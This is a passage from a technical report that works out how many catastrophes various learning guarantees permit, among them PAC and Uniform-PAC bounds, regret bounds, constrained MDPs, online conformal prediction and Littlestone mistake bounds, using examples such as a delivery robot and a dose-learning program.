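and over T episodes it allows εT/C extra catastrophes on average. If a day's work by the file assistant is worth 1, a catastrophe loses the whole day's value and ε is 0.01, the learner may cause a catastrophe on one day in a hundred. Over a million assistant-days that comes to 10,000. The permitted risk is higher if the riskier policy gains value elsewhere, for instance by working faster, because the gain makes up part of the loss. It also comes on top of any catastrophes that the best policy causes.

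Making ε smaller helps with these permanent shortfalls but lengthens the learning phase. In many PAC bounds, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε is limited to B/ε², where B depends on the problem, and during those episodes the learner may cause a catastrophe every time. With C at 1, the total permitted is about

B/ε² + εT.

If B is 1, which is optimistic, the best ε for a million episodes is about 0.013, and the total is about 19,000. For a billion episodes, the total is about 1.9 million. With the best ε for each T, the total grows as T to the power ⅔, the same rate that Dann and colleagues find when they convert a PAC bound of this form into a regret bound.

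Weighting catastrophes more heavily also lengthens the learning phase. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post on an idea by the researcher Jessica Taylor, studies a learner that practises before deployment and then has to choose an adviser that almost never causes a catastrophe. The learner's payoff is the reward minus a penalty, which is the risk of catastrophe divided by a small tolerance. A smaller tolerance widens the range of payoffs. A standard PAC method then needs a very large number of practice rounds, because it may take many samples to find the rare inputs on which an adviser fails.

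The post's remedy is to practise on inputs the learner suspects are dangerous. This can save a lot of time if the guess about where the danger lies is accurate to within a known factor, though the post concedes that such a guess may be very hard to find. It also assumes that failures during practice are harmless, either because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers judge a proposed action without carrying it out.

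### A PAC bound for every ε at once

Dann and colleagues proposed a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC, to remove the permanent shortfall. An ordinary PAC bound fixes one ε in advance. Under Uniform-PAC, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε stays within its limit for every ε simultaneously. A learner can't stay at a shortfall of ε/2 forever, because it would eventually exceed the limit for ε/3. With the same probability, its policies converge to the best one.

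Earlier algorithms fail to meet this standard partly because of how they handle uncertainty. They keep a margin of uncertainty around their estimate for each action, and in some of them the margin widens slowly as the total number of episodes grows. An action that the algorithm had rejected then becomes uncertain again, so the algorithm keeps returning to it forever. In UBEV, the algorithm by Dann and colleagues, the margin for an action depends only on how often the algorithm has tried that action, so it doesn't widen while the action goes untried.

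The permitted total still grows with T. Suppose that, for every ε, at most B/ε² episodes have a shortfall above ε. If the kth largest shortfall is g, at least k episodes have a shortfall of g or more, so k is at most about B/g², and g is at most about √(B/k). Summing √(B/k) over k from 1 to T gives a total of at most 2√(BT). With B = C = 1, this allows 2,000 extra catastrophes in a million episodes and 63,000 in a billion, compared with 19,000 and 1.9 million for the best ordinary PAC bound. For UBEV, B grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the fourth power of the episode's length, so real limits would be much higher.

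If there are finitely many policies to choose from, Uniform-PAC caps the number of episodes in which the learner uses a suboptimal one. The cap is about B/g², where g is the smallest non-zero shortfall of any policy. But if two policies differ only by a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, g may be as small as one in a million, which puts the cap at a trillion episodes.

The guarantee can also still fail, with small probability δ. Nothing limits the shortfalls when it does, so the expected count can still contain a term of δT, as it does for the frozen filter.

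### Sublinear regret

Regret is the gap between a learner's total performance and that of a reference policy over the same T steps. Much of online learning theory aims for sublinear regret, often with bounds of order √T.

Suppose the only thing that matters is catastrophes, and each one costs 1. Then

E[N_T] ≤ (expected catastrophes of the reference policy) + (bound on expected regret).

If the regret bound is exactly √T over T rounds, the learner may cause up to 1,000 more catastrophes than the reference policy in a million rounds, and up to about 31,600 more in a billion. If the reference policy causes one catastrophe every thousand rounds, the learner's total over a billion rounds is above a million even if its regret is small.

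Assigning a larger loss to catastrophes does not reduce the number that a standard regret bound permits, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss in a round. If a catastrophe has loss M, the bound becomes M√T, and dividing by M to convert it back into a number of catastrophes gives √T again. The learner may still behave differently under the heavier penalty.

Plaut and colleagues (2024) point out that sublinear regret permits arbitrarily many mistakes, and arbitrarily severe ones, as long as average regret goes to zero. A regret bound of T^0.9 is sublinear, but over a million rounds it allows a single loss of 250,000 units. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, where total regret goes to zero.

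A learner that relies on its own experience has a reason to keep making mistakes. Suppose a hospital's program chooses between two treatments, and after some trials one looks slightly worse. If the program might drop that treatment for good, it risks dropping the better one because of unlucky results. It would then lose a fixed amount with every later patient, so its expected regret would grow in proportion to T. To keep expected regret sublinear, the program has to keep giving some patients the treatment that looks worse, so there is no finite limit on the number of mistakes it makes.

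Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound, for small enough ε, and sublinear expected regret on all problems with two options. Uniform-PAC avoids this conflict because its regret bound holds only with high probability, so with probability up to δ the algorithm may permanently stop choosing the better option.

### Safety constraints and square-root violations

A constrained Markov decision process separates safety from reward. The learner tries to maximize reward while keeping its expected cost per episode within a budget b. The theory gives one bound on lost reward and another on budget violations.

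Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, measure violation by the signed sum of cost minus budget, so spending under budget offsets spending over it, and a negative total counts as zero. Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 0.01 collisions a day. It averages 0.03 a day for its first hundred days, while it learns, and then has none for two hundred days. The early excess is two collisions and the later slack is also two, so the measured violation is zero, even though the expected number of collisions is three.

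For a cost that counts catastrophes, unlike one such as a drone's distance from a wall, this offsetting doesn't distort the total. Three hundred days at 0.01 a day allow exactly three collisions. In general,

E[N_T] ≤ bT + violation,

with each episode as one round. The term that grows fastest is usually bT, which comes from the budget and not from the learning. A fleet that makes a million robot-days at this budget may have 10,000 collisions even with no violation at all.

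The natural budget for irreversible harm is zero. Because the number of catastrophes can't be negative, no policy can come in under this budget, so the signed sum equals the sum of the excesses alone, and both equal the expected number of catastrophes. But many results in this field rely on Slater's condition, which fails here because it requires some policy to stay strictly below the budget.

To find a near-best policy that never exceeds its budget, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues needs a number of learning episodes proportional to 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin between the budget and the safest policy's catastrophe rate. If the safest policy causes no catastrophes, ζ equals the budget, so tightening the budget from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies the learning episodes by 100 million.

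Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, do without the condition, so their bounds apply even with a budget of zero. They also bound the positive violation, which is the sum of the excesses alone. When costs come from a fixed distribution, the positive violation over T episodes is, with probability at least 1 − 16δ, at most

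18 L|X| √(2T|A| ln(2mT|X||A|/δ)),

where L is the number of decisions in an episode, |X| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and m the number of constraints.

Suppose a small problem has five decisions per episode, ten states, four actions and one constraint, which forbids catastrophes. At most one catastrophe can occur per episode. With δ at 0.001, the bound for a million episodes is 12.8 million catastrophes, which is more than the number of episodes and so excludes nothing. The bound first drops below one catastrophe per episode at around 200 million episodes. It is 455 million for a billion episodes and about 16 billion, or 1.6% of episodes, for a trillion. The description "of order √T" leaves out the constants, so a reader who took it literally would expect about 1,000, 32,000 and a million violations for a million, a billion and a trillion episodes.

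Constants like these tend to be conservative. In simulations on small artificial problems, the algorithm by Stradi and colleagues had fewer violations than two earlier methods, and it may well do far better than its bound in practice. But a developer who wants a guarantee can rely only on the bound.

Violations accumulate partly because the algorithm is optimistic about unfamiliar actions. It estimates each action's cost as the average so far minus an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as the algorithm tries the action more often. With the numbers above and a million episodes, an action that causes a catastrophe half the time can look acceptable for about the first 200 tries and cause about a hundred catastrophes. An action with a one-in-a-hundred risk can cause more in total, about 5,000, because it takes about 500,000 tries to detect.

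The problem is harder still when costs can change arbitrarily between episodes. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mannor and others that no learner can then guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation. Their own algorithm keeps the violation bound but guarantees only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best possible reward, where ρ is the margin by which the safest policy can stay below the budget. With a budget of zero catastrophes, ρ is zero, so the guaranteed fraction is also zero.

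Some work does better than √T, including *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026). Other methods avoid violations by starting from a policy already known to be safe.

### A thousand bad answers in a row

Paul Christiano's research agenda centres on iterated amplification, a plan to train AI systems by breaking hard questions into simpler ones that people can help to answer. In an online discussion of the agenda, a critic imagined a model whose regret so far was 1,000 below the proven limit. The model could answer its next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound, so repeating a question a few times would not guarantee that at least one answer was right.

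The defender of the plan accepted this in reply, and wanted only the bound's guarantee that the model's average performance on any sequence of questions is almost as good as that of any model in a comparison class. The model could give a bad result 1,000 times in a row, so anyone who needed a guaranteed good result would have to run it 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training.

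This is reasonable when someone can check each answer and discard the wrong ones, since a wrong answer then wastes only computing time. It doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately. If each of the 1,001 attempts is a command run on somebody's files, the first thousand may all erase something before the good one runs.

The critic also asked what happens if training never uses up the permitted regret. The remaining errors could then come after deployment, when unfamiliar questions require more human feedback, which people may give much more slowly than the model works. The defender agreed that this could happen and said the same was true of any machine-learning system. He was fairly optimistic that the simplest parts of the system could learn enough from people to handle unfamiliar questions, but acknowledged that if they couldn't, it was unclear whether anything could be done formally.

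## What online conformal prediction promises

A system can give vaguer answers when it encounters unfamiliar cases after deployment. Online conformal prediction uses this to guarantee a long-run error rate close to a chosen level. It widens the system's answers after errors and narrows them after successes, and the guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even if new cases look nothing like old ones.

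### Prediction sets

Suppose a delivery robot predicts, once a second, how far away the nearest pedestrian will be a second later. A single figure such as 4 metres will almost always be slightly off, so the robot gives a range instead, such as 3.2 to 4.8 metres. Statisticians call this range a prediction set. A miscoverage, or miss, occurs when the true distance lies outside it.

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how wide the set should be. If the robot has 999 earlier predictions, it can sort their errors by size and use the 900th smallest, here 0.8 metres, as its margin on either side. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900, however good or bad the predictor is.

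This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. If it starts to rain and pedestrians begin to run, the errors grow and the old margin misses more than 10% of the time. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) found this with forecasts of how much share prices would move each day. For the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of a method with a fixed 90% setting fell below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the paper's adaptive method stayed near 90%.

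### How the sets adjust

The adaptive method keeps a number α_t, the share of past errors that the current margin leaves out. At 0.1 the margin covers 90% of past errors, and a lower α_t gives a wider margin. After each round the robot checks the true distance and updates:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the values Gibbs and Candès used for share prices, α_t falls by 0.0045 after a miss and rises by 0.0005 after a success. Nine successes therefore offset one miss, so α_t has no net change when the robot misses one round in ten.

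If α_t drops below 0, the robot issues the full set, which contains every possible distance. If α_t rises above 1, it issues the empty set. These rules keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. A full set can't miss, so α_t always rises when it is below 0. It therefore can't fall more than one step below 0, and every step is smaller than γ. Likewise, an empty set always misses, so α_t always falls when it is above 1 and can't exceed 1 by more than one step.

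### From the update rule to a number of misses

Let M_T be the number of misses in T rounds. Adding up all the updates makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − M_T).

Rearranged, this is

M_T = αT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

Since α_{T+1} has to lie between −γ and 1 + γ,

αT − (1 − α_1 + γ)/γ ≤ M_T ≤ αT + (α_1 + γ)/γ.

With α and α_1 at 0.1, γ at 0.005 and 10,000 rounds, the robot makes between 819 and 1,021 misses. Gibbs and Candès state a limit of 181 misses either side of αT, but their proof gives the tighter upper limit of 1,021.

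| Rounds | Fewest misses | Most misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 121 | 0% to 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 819 | 1,021 | 8.2% to 10.2% |
| 1 million | 99,819 | 100,021 | 9.98% to 10.002% |
| 1 billion | 99,999,819 | 100,000,021 | 10.0000% |

This guarantee is in some ways much stronger than a PAC bound. It applies to the actual number of misses on every run, doesn't depend on avoiding an unlucky training sample, and holds even if an adversary picks the data. But because it keeps the count close to αT from below as well as above, the robot is certain to miss nearly a hundred million times in a billion rounds.

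The allowance of 21 extra misses applies separately to each copy that keeps its own α_t, so a thousand robots that each run for 10,000 rounds could make 1,021,000 misses in total. If they could share one α_t and update it after every prediction, the limit would be 1,000,021.

A larger γ narrows the window. With γ = 0.05, the count can be at most 3 above αT or 19 below it. But each miss then lowers α_t by 0.045, so three misses in a row from the starting value lead to full sets. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept α_t fairly stable while letting it follow changes in the data.

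### Misses the method has to make

The lower limit applies even to a robot whose predictions are always exactly right. Its α_t rises by 0.0005 every round and passes 1 after about 1,800 rounds, when the robot has to issue an empty set and miss. The miss takes α_t back below 1 and nine successes bring it up again, so from then on the robot misses one round in ten. Over 10,000 rounds it misses 820 times, one more than the minimum.

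An empty set could also be dangerous. If the robot brakes whenever its range includes a distance under one metre, an empty range will never make it brake.

A developer who only needs an upper limit does not need empty sets. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, proves almost the same upper limit for a version that issues the full set whenever α_t is at or below 0 and any set the rest of the time. If α_t can keep rising, however, it would reach 5.1 after 10,000 rounds without a miss, and the robot could then miss more than 900 times in a row before its sets began to widen. Capping α_t at 1 prevents this and preserves the upper limit, because the cap only lowers α_t and so makes later sets wider.

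Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) take a similar approach in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, with a filter that determines when a robot should hand control to a backup policy. When α_t is above 1, their filter uses a margin of zero instead of an empty set, so their theorem gives only an upper bound on the error rate.

### Aiming for no misses at all

Gibbs and Candès assume that α is above zero, but the upper half of their argument still works when α equals zero. The update becomes

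α_{t+1} = α_t − γ err_t,

so α_t can fall but never rise. Starting from 0.1 with γ at 0.005, twenty misses bring it to 0 and the next takes it below. The robot issues full sets from then on, so it can never miss more than 21 times, however long it runs. This is a cap on the total, the strongest kind of limit in the table at the start of the report.

The drawback is that the robot may stop being useful. If its range always includes every possible distance, it must always allow for a pedestrian right in front of it, so it stands still. It may reach this state quickly. If conditions are steady and the margin is accurate, so that the chance of a miss is close to α_t, the first twenty misses take about 720 rounds on average, or 12 minutes. The margin then equals the largest error so far, and only a larger error can cause the last miss. The chance that the error in round t is larger than all previous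 ones is about 1/t, so in half of all runs the last miss comes before the robot has doubled its running time, but in some it takes a very long time.

A target slightly above zero leads to much the same behaviour. With α and α_1 at one in a million and γ still at 0.005, the robot can miss at most twice in a million rounds. But a single miss lowers α_t to about −0.005, and it rises by only five billionths per round afterwards. The robot therefore issues full sets for about a million rounds after each miss. In general, α_t takes roughly 1/α successful rounds to recover from a miss. A developer can get a very low miss rate this way, but after a miss, the method may keep the rate low by issuing sets that contain no useful information.

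### What the average leaves out

A miss rate of 10% is compatible with long runs of misses, and a long record of success makes the longest possible run longer. When α_t is 0.1, the robot can miss at most 23 times in a row before a full set stops the run. If it has done so well that α_t is just above 1, it can miss 223 times in a row, which is nearly four minutes of wrong predictions.

A method can also reach the target average coverage with sets that contain no information. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, show that it can do so exactly with sets that are always either full or empty. A robot could predict "any distance" in nine rounds out of ten and "no distance" in the tenth, without looking at the street, and its coverage would be exactly 90%.

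Liang and colleagues therefore measure the gap in each round between the target and the chance of coverage given everything seen so far, and add up the gaps. For the robot that never looks, the gap is 0.1 in nine rounds and 0.9 in the tenth, an average of 0.18. When the data are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, their method keeps the total gap to order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average gap goes to zero. The robot that never looks can't meet this bound. But meeting it doesn't reduce the number of misses, because a method with no gap at all still misses in 10% of rounds.

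Long-run coverage also does not control which rounds have the misses. Pedestrians may be easy to predict on quiet streets and hard in crowds. A robot that spends a tenth of its time in crowds could miss every time there, never miss elsewhere, and still have 90% coverage.

The method widens its sets only after a miss, so it must miss before it can adjust to dangerous conditions. Huriot and colleagues acknowledge this about their filter and describe early violations as the feedback that makes it more cautious. In their remarks on a series of similar tasks, the early tasks in effect calibrate the filter for the later ones, which is sensible only if the early violations are recoverable.

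### From a miss to a catastrophe

Most misses are harmless. If the robot predicts that a pedestrian is 3.2 to 4.8 metres away and the true distance is 6 metres, the robot has more room than it predicted. If the true distance is 2.9 metres, it has less room than it predicted but can still stop. A collision can happen without a miss, for example if the pedestrian is half a metre away, within the predicted range, and the brakes fail.

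As with the command filter's errors, a limit on misses limits catastrophes only if every catastrophe requires a miss. In that case N_T ≤ M_T, and the robot can have at most 1,021 collisions in 10,000 rounds. That bound is too weak to justify deployment. The actual number of collisions is probably far lower, since few misses lead to one, but the guarantee doesn't limit the fraction that do. If one miss in a thousand causes a collision, 1,021 misses would mean about one collision, and the roughly 100,000 misses allowed in a million rounds would mean about a hundred. The fraction has to be estimated from other evidence, and it may change with the weather or the street.

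In the filter by Huriot and colleagues, a miss is even less closely tied to a catastrophe. The filter relies on a learned score that is meant to be positive when the robot can stay safe. It predicts the score after the main controller's next action, subtracts an adaptive margin, and switches to the backup policy if the result is too low. The theorem limits the share of steps with a miss, meaning that the next score is lower than the predicted score minus the margin. Huriot and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't make failure inevitable, because the score is only an approximation and the backup policy may still recover. Presumably the score can also be high just before a crash, and they don't certify that the backup policy is safe. They describe the result as a "soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee." In tests on a simulated car and a standard navigation benchmark,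 the filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

### Weighting misses by the harm they do

The standard update takes the same step after a near miss as after a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this weakness "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. Their method gives each violation of a safety limit a severity c between 0 and 1, and counts a miss with a violation as 1 + wc misses, where w is a weight that the designer chooses. A severe violation therefore widens the margin more than a slight one.

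The controller in their method may choose an action only if the predicted result clears the margin, so the machine can break its safety limit only if the prediction missed. Standard coverage guarantees don't establish this link between misses and violations. The link depends on some permitted action always existing, such as emergency braking or hovering. Under this assumption, Wu and colleagues prove that in the long run the machine breaks its limit in at most a fraction α of steps, and that the average severity per step is at most α/w.

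They tested the method on four simulated systems, with tasks that deliberately rewarded the controller for leaving the safe region. One was MountainCar, a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. The runs lasted 10,000 steps, so their rates at α = 0.1 translate into these totals:

| Method | Violation rate | Violations in 10,000 steps | Total severity |
|---|---|---|---|
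| Standard adaptive conformal inference | 5.98% | 598 | 37.6 |
| Cost-aware method | 1.53% | 153 | 7.9 |

The new method cut violations by about three quarters and total severity by slightly more, but its task score was about 7% worse. Both methods stayed well below the roughly 1,000 violations the theorem permits. In another simulation, whose dynamics changed partway through, the cost-aware controller recovered after one violation, while the standard one had ten over the same period.

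Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds only the long-run average harm, although they write that their two limits ensure that "cumulative harm remains bounded." If α is 0.1 and w is 10, the permitted average is 0.01 per step, which adds up to about 100 units of harm over 10,000 steps and 10,000 units over a million. Over a finite number of steps T, their bound on the average has an extra term proportional to 1/T. This term adds only a constant to the total, so the permitted total still grows in proportion to T.

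A designer who knows T in advance could bound the total with the same formula by making w grow with T. For 10,000 steps with α and α_1 at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, a weight of 1,000 limits the total severity to about two units. But one violation of full severity would then lower α_t by about 5, and α_t regains only 0.0005 per step, so the controller would have to use its widest margin for about 10,000 steps, the length of the whole run. As with a very low α, the total stays small because the controller is extremely cautious after the first serious failure. This approach is useful only if the machine can still do its job with the widest margin.

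### Budgets that hold at every moment

Adaptive conformal inference lets the count run somewhat ahead of αT, by up to 21 misses in the robot's case. Liu studies a stricter rule that allows no excess at any time:

M_t ≤ αt for every t.

When α is 0.1, the first nine sets must be full, because a single miss would break the rule. Liu's example is a factory that inspects parts and can afford one extra repair for every ten. If the factory misses a second fault before the twentieth part, it has no money to correct it, and a good record later in the year doesn't help.

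A simple guard enforces the rule for any data by replacing the planned set with a full one whenever another miss would break the budget. Liu asks how much larger the sets must therefore be than the smallest sets that miss with probability α each time. Some extra size is unavoidable even if the designer knows the distribution exactly, because random misses will sometimes bunch together and use up the budget.

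The smallest possible expected total of extra set size depends on when it is measured. If it matters only at a final round fixed in advance, the total is of order log T. Keeping it low at every round raises the order to T^(1/3), because the method must always keep some budget in reserve. If the measure is the worst moment of each run, averaged over runs, the order rises to √T. For a million rounds, log T is about 14, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. These rates assume independent data from an unchanging distribution and a particular curved relationship between coverage and set size.

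All three grow more slowly than T, so the extra size per round goes to zero. It can already be small over a few thousand rounds. Liu predicted ranges for Californian house prices in runs of 5,160 rounds. The adaptive method alone exceeded the budget in every run, by up to 12 misses. Adding the guard kept every run within budget and made the ranges only 2.9% wider on average with one prediction model and 4.1% wider with another. The miss rate fell slightly, from 10.00% to 9.84%, or from 516 misses to about 508.

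The budget is hard, meaning that no run may exceed it at any moment, but it grows without limit. Every ten rounds add another permitted miss, so after a million rounds the budget is 100,000. This makes sense for the factory, which earns more money for repairs as it processes more parts. But no earnings can repair irreversible harm, so a suitable budget for it would stay fixed. Once the system had used up that budget, the guard would have to issue full sets forever, as the robot does when α is zero.

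### What a steady count costs

The perfect robot's forced misses raise the question of what is lost by enforcing the tight window around αT when nothing is wrong with the data. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, answer it for methods that keep the number of misses within κT^(1−β) of αT on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant. The allowed gap is proportional to T when β is 0, which hardly restricts anything, but only a constant when β is 1, as in adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size.

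They compare a method with an ideal one on independent data from an unchanging distribution. The ideal method knows the distribution and misses with probability exactly α in every round. They count the rounds in which one method misses and the other doesn't. The lowest achievable count is of order √T if β is at most ½, and of order T^β if β is larger. The table gives both quantities for a million rounds, with κ and the other constants set to one.

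| β | Permitted distance from αT | Order of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,849 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 15,849 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The change comes at ½ because the ideal method's misses vary by chance, like tosses of a biased coin. Over a million rounds with α at 0.1, their number typically strays from 100,000 by about 300, which is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000,000). A window much wider than √T allows these fluctuations, so the method falls short of the ideal only because it has to learn the distribution, which no method can avoid. A narrower window forces the method to correct repeatedly for harmless fluctuations. With β at 1, its output differs from the ideal method's in a fixed share of all rounds.

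The best method in the paper follows ordinary conformal prediction until the count reaches the edge of the window, then intervenes explicitly. If one more miss would take the count too high, it issues a full set, and if one more success would take it too low, it issues an empty set to force a miss. In simulations of 250,000 rounds, the interventions caused almost no performance loss at β = 0.3, while at β = 0.7 the loss grew roughly as T^0.7. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps did worse under the same limits. In theory its performance loss is of order T^((1+β)/2), which is T^0.75 at β = ½, where the best method achieves √T.

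For safety, only the window's upper limit matters. Gui and colleagues also treat windows with different limits above and below, and find that the looser side determines the cost. A developer who only wants to prevent too many misses can therefore combine a tight upper limit with a loose lower one without increasing the order of the cost. The tight window around αT has a high cost because it also prevents the system from doing better than its target. Even with a tight upper limit, the system is still allowed about αT misses.

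### Guarantees for a whole trip

When catastrophes are terminal, the developer needs to limit the chance of any miss during a run. Conformal prediction can do this by treating a whole trip as one case. Suppose every delivery trip takes 100 rounds. The developer records the largest error the robot made on each of 999 past trips and uses the 990th smallest of these errors as the margin throughout the next trip. If that trip is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the robot has a 99% chance of completing all 100 rounds without a miss.

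Long-run coverage gives no such assurance. Over the same 100 rounds, the theorem for adaptive conformal inference with α at 0.1 allows up to 31 misses and does not bound the probability of at least one.

The developer could also split the 1% among the rounds by the union bound, allowing each a 0.01% chance of a miss. Setting the margin this way requires at least 9,999 comparable single-round errors. Using the largest error per trip requires about the same minimum amount of data, at least 99 trips or 9,900 rounds. But large errors often cluster in certain trips, with many in a trip through a crowd and none in a trip down an empty street. Using the largest error per trip accounts for this and will usually give a narrower margin.

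The stronger guarantee requires exchangeability, which adaptive conformal inference doesn't need. If the new trip goes through a busier district than the recorded ones, the 99% guarantee no longer holds. The margin itself can also make the guarantee fail, because a robot with a wider margin stops more often, and pedestrians may walk closer to a robot that keeps stopping.

The number of steps is also fixed. The 1% applies to one trip of 100 rounds, so over a million trips it permits an average of 10,000 trips with at least one miss. To get the same 99% assurance for a whole deployment, the developer would have to treat the deployment as a single case and compare it with at least 99 earlier deployments of the same length.

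## Guarantees that bound the total number of failures

With a target of zero, the delivery robot never misses more than 21 times, but it does this by standing still. A learner can have a cap on its errors and stay useful if every error permanently rules out some wrong ideas, until none are left.

### Mistake bounds

Suppose a hospital's program must learn the highest safe dose of a drug, which is a whole number of milligrams from 0 to 7. Doctors request doses, the program labels each one safe or harmful, and someone then tells it the right answer. In 1988 the computer scientist Nick Littlestone analysed how many errors such a learner makes if an adversary picks the requests. The adversary may choose each answer after seeing the program's prediction, as long as at least one value for the highest safe dose fits all the answers so far.

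The adversary starts by requesting 4 mg, and each answer determines the next request.

| Answer for 4 mg | Second request | Answer | Third request | Limits still possible before the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | 2 mg | harmful | 1 mg | 0 or 1 |
| harmful | 2 mg | safe | 3 mg | 2 or 3 |
| safe | 6 mg | harmful | 5 mg | 4 or 5 |
| safe | 6 mg | safe | 7 mg | 6 or 7 |

The adversary always gives the opposite of the program's prediction and follows that branch, so the program makes three errors. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) defines a Littlestone tree as a branching plan of this kind in which each path fits at least one rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree, which is three here.

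The program can also limit itself to three errors. Before each prediction, it divides the rules that still fit into those that call the dose safe and those that call it harmful. It computes the Littlestone dimension of each group and predicts with the group whose dimension is higher. If the dimension of all the remaining rules is d, the two groups can't both have dimension d, because the new request would join their trees into one of depth d + 1. Each error therefore leaves a group of lower dimension, so the program makes at most d more errors however long it runs.

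For dose limits, the dimension is the number of times the adversary can halve the list of possibilities. With 1,001 possible limits the cap is 9 errors, and with a million it is 19. For any finite class, the cap is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, but this bound can be too large to be useful. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, it is 16 billion errors.

The cap covers both harmful approvals and wrongful refusals. The cautious program approves only doses up to the highest one already shown to be safe, so it never harms anyone. But an adversary who requests 1 mg, 2 mg and so on up to 7 mg can make it wrongly refuse seven times. With 1,001 possible limits, it could wrongly refuse a thousand doses, while the other program would make at most nine errors, all of which might harm a patient.

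Both caps hold only if the class contains a rule that is always right and the program is given the right answer after every round. If one answer in a thousand is random noise, no cap is possible.

### An adversary who keeps halving the gap

If the highest safe dose can instead be any number between 0 and 1, the VC dimension of these rules is still one. With random requests, the program described earlier made about 14 errors in a million rounds, but an adversary who chooses the requests can make it fail in every round.

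| Round | Request | Prediction | Answer | The limit now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | safe | harmful | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | harmful | safe | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | harmful | safe | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | safe | harmful | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

After 20 rounds the gap is less than a millionth wide and the program has made 20 errors. The adversary can keep forcing errors forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite and no mistake bound exists. If the program guesses at random, it still makes errors in half of all rounds on average.

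Rounding doses to the nearest thousandth would restore the cap of nine. Even without rounding, the halving keeps the later requests very close to the limit. If a dose slightly over the limit is only slightly risky, the total harm stays bounded even though the adversary can keep forcing errors forever.

### Finite totals with no common cap

A learner can make a finite number of errors in every run even when no fixed cap holds across all runs. Suppose the file assistant copies files in batches and has to learn the largest batch that a storage system can take without corrupting any. The limit is a whole number with no known upper bound. The assistant predicts that every batch will work until one fails. If the first failure is a batch of 1,000 files, a thousand limits remain possible and the assistant makes at most nine more errors. If the first failure is a batch of a million, it makes at most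 19 more. An adversary can always raise the total by starting with a bigger batch.

Bousquet and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee a finite number of errors on every sequence exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. The batch limits have trees of every finite depth but no infinite one, because if the first request is a batch of N files, only N limits remain on the branch where it fails, so that branch must end. The limits between 0 and 1 have an infinite tree because the range of remaining limits can always be halved again.

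The same distinction affects learners that train on random cases. If there is no infinite Littlestone tree, the best learner's expected error after n cases is at most Ce^(−cn), where the constants C and c depend on the distribution of cases. If that learner retrains after every round, its expected total number of errors is finite, roughly C/c when c is small. The developer can't compute this number in advance without knowing the distribution. If there is an infinite tree, no learner's expected error can fall faster than about 1/n for every distribution, and the sum of 1/n grows without limit.

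A finite number of errors doesn't by itself guarantee the exponential rate. Bousquet and colleagues point out that, with random data, the round of the last error is random too, and there is no bound on how often it comes very late. They therefore run the learner on several separate batches of data and combine the results. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) extends the exponential rate to problems with many possible labels, and *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) drops the assumption that rules in the class can get arbitrarily close to perfect.

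### Knowing that the last error is over

*Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees* (Wu and Santhanam, 2020) studies a learner that faces random cases and a true rule fixed from the start. Suppose the requested doses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule is a limit on the safe dose. If the limit can be any real number, no program makes only finitely many errors with probability 1 for every possible limit. If the limit must be a ratio of whole numbers, some program does, even though there are such ratios arbitrarily close to every real number.

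Fractions can be put in a list: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on. The program predicts with the first fraction in the list that fits all the answers so far. Each error rules out the fraction the program was using, so if the true limit is kth in the list, the program makes at most k − 1 errors. A limit of 0.637 is roughly 300,000th, so the program would make at most about 300,000 errors, and far fewer with random requests. *Non-uniform Consistency of Online Learning with Random Sampling* (2021) states that, in general, finitely many errors are possible with two labels if and only if the class is "effectively countable," meaning that all the rules that differ noticeably can be put in a list.

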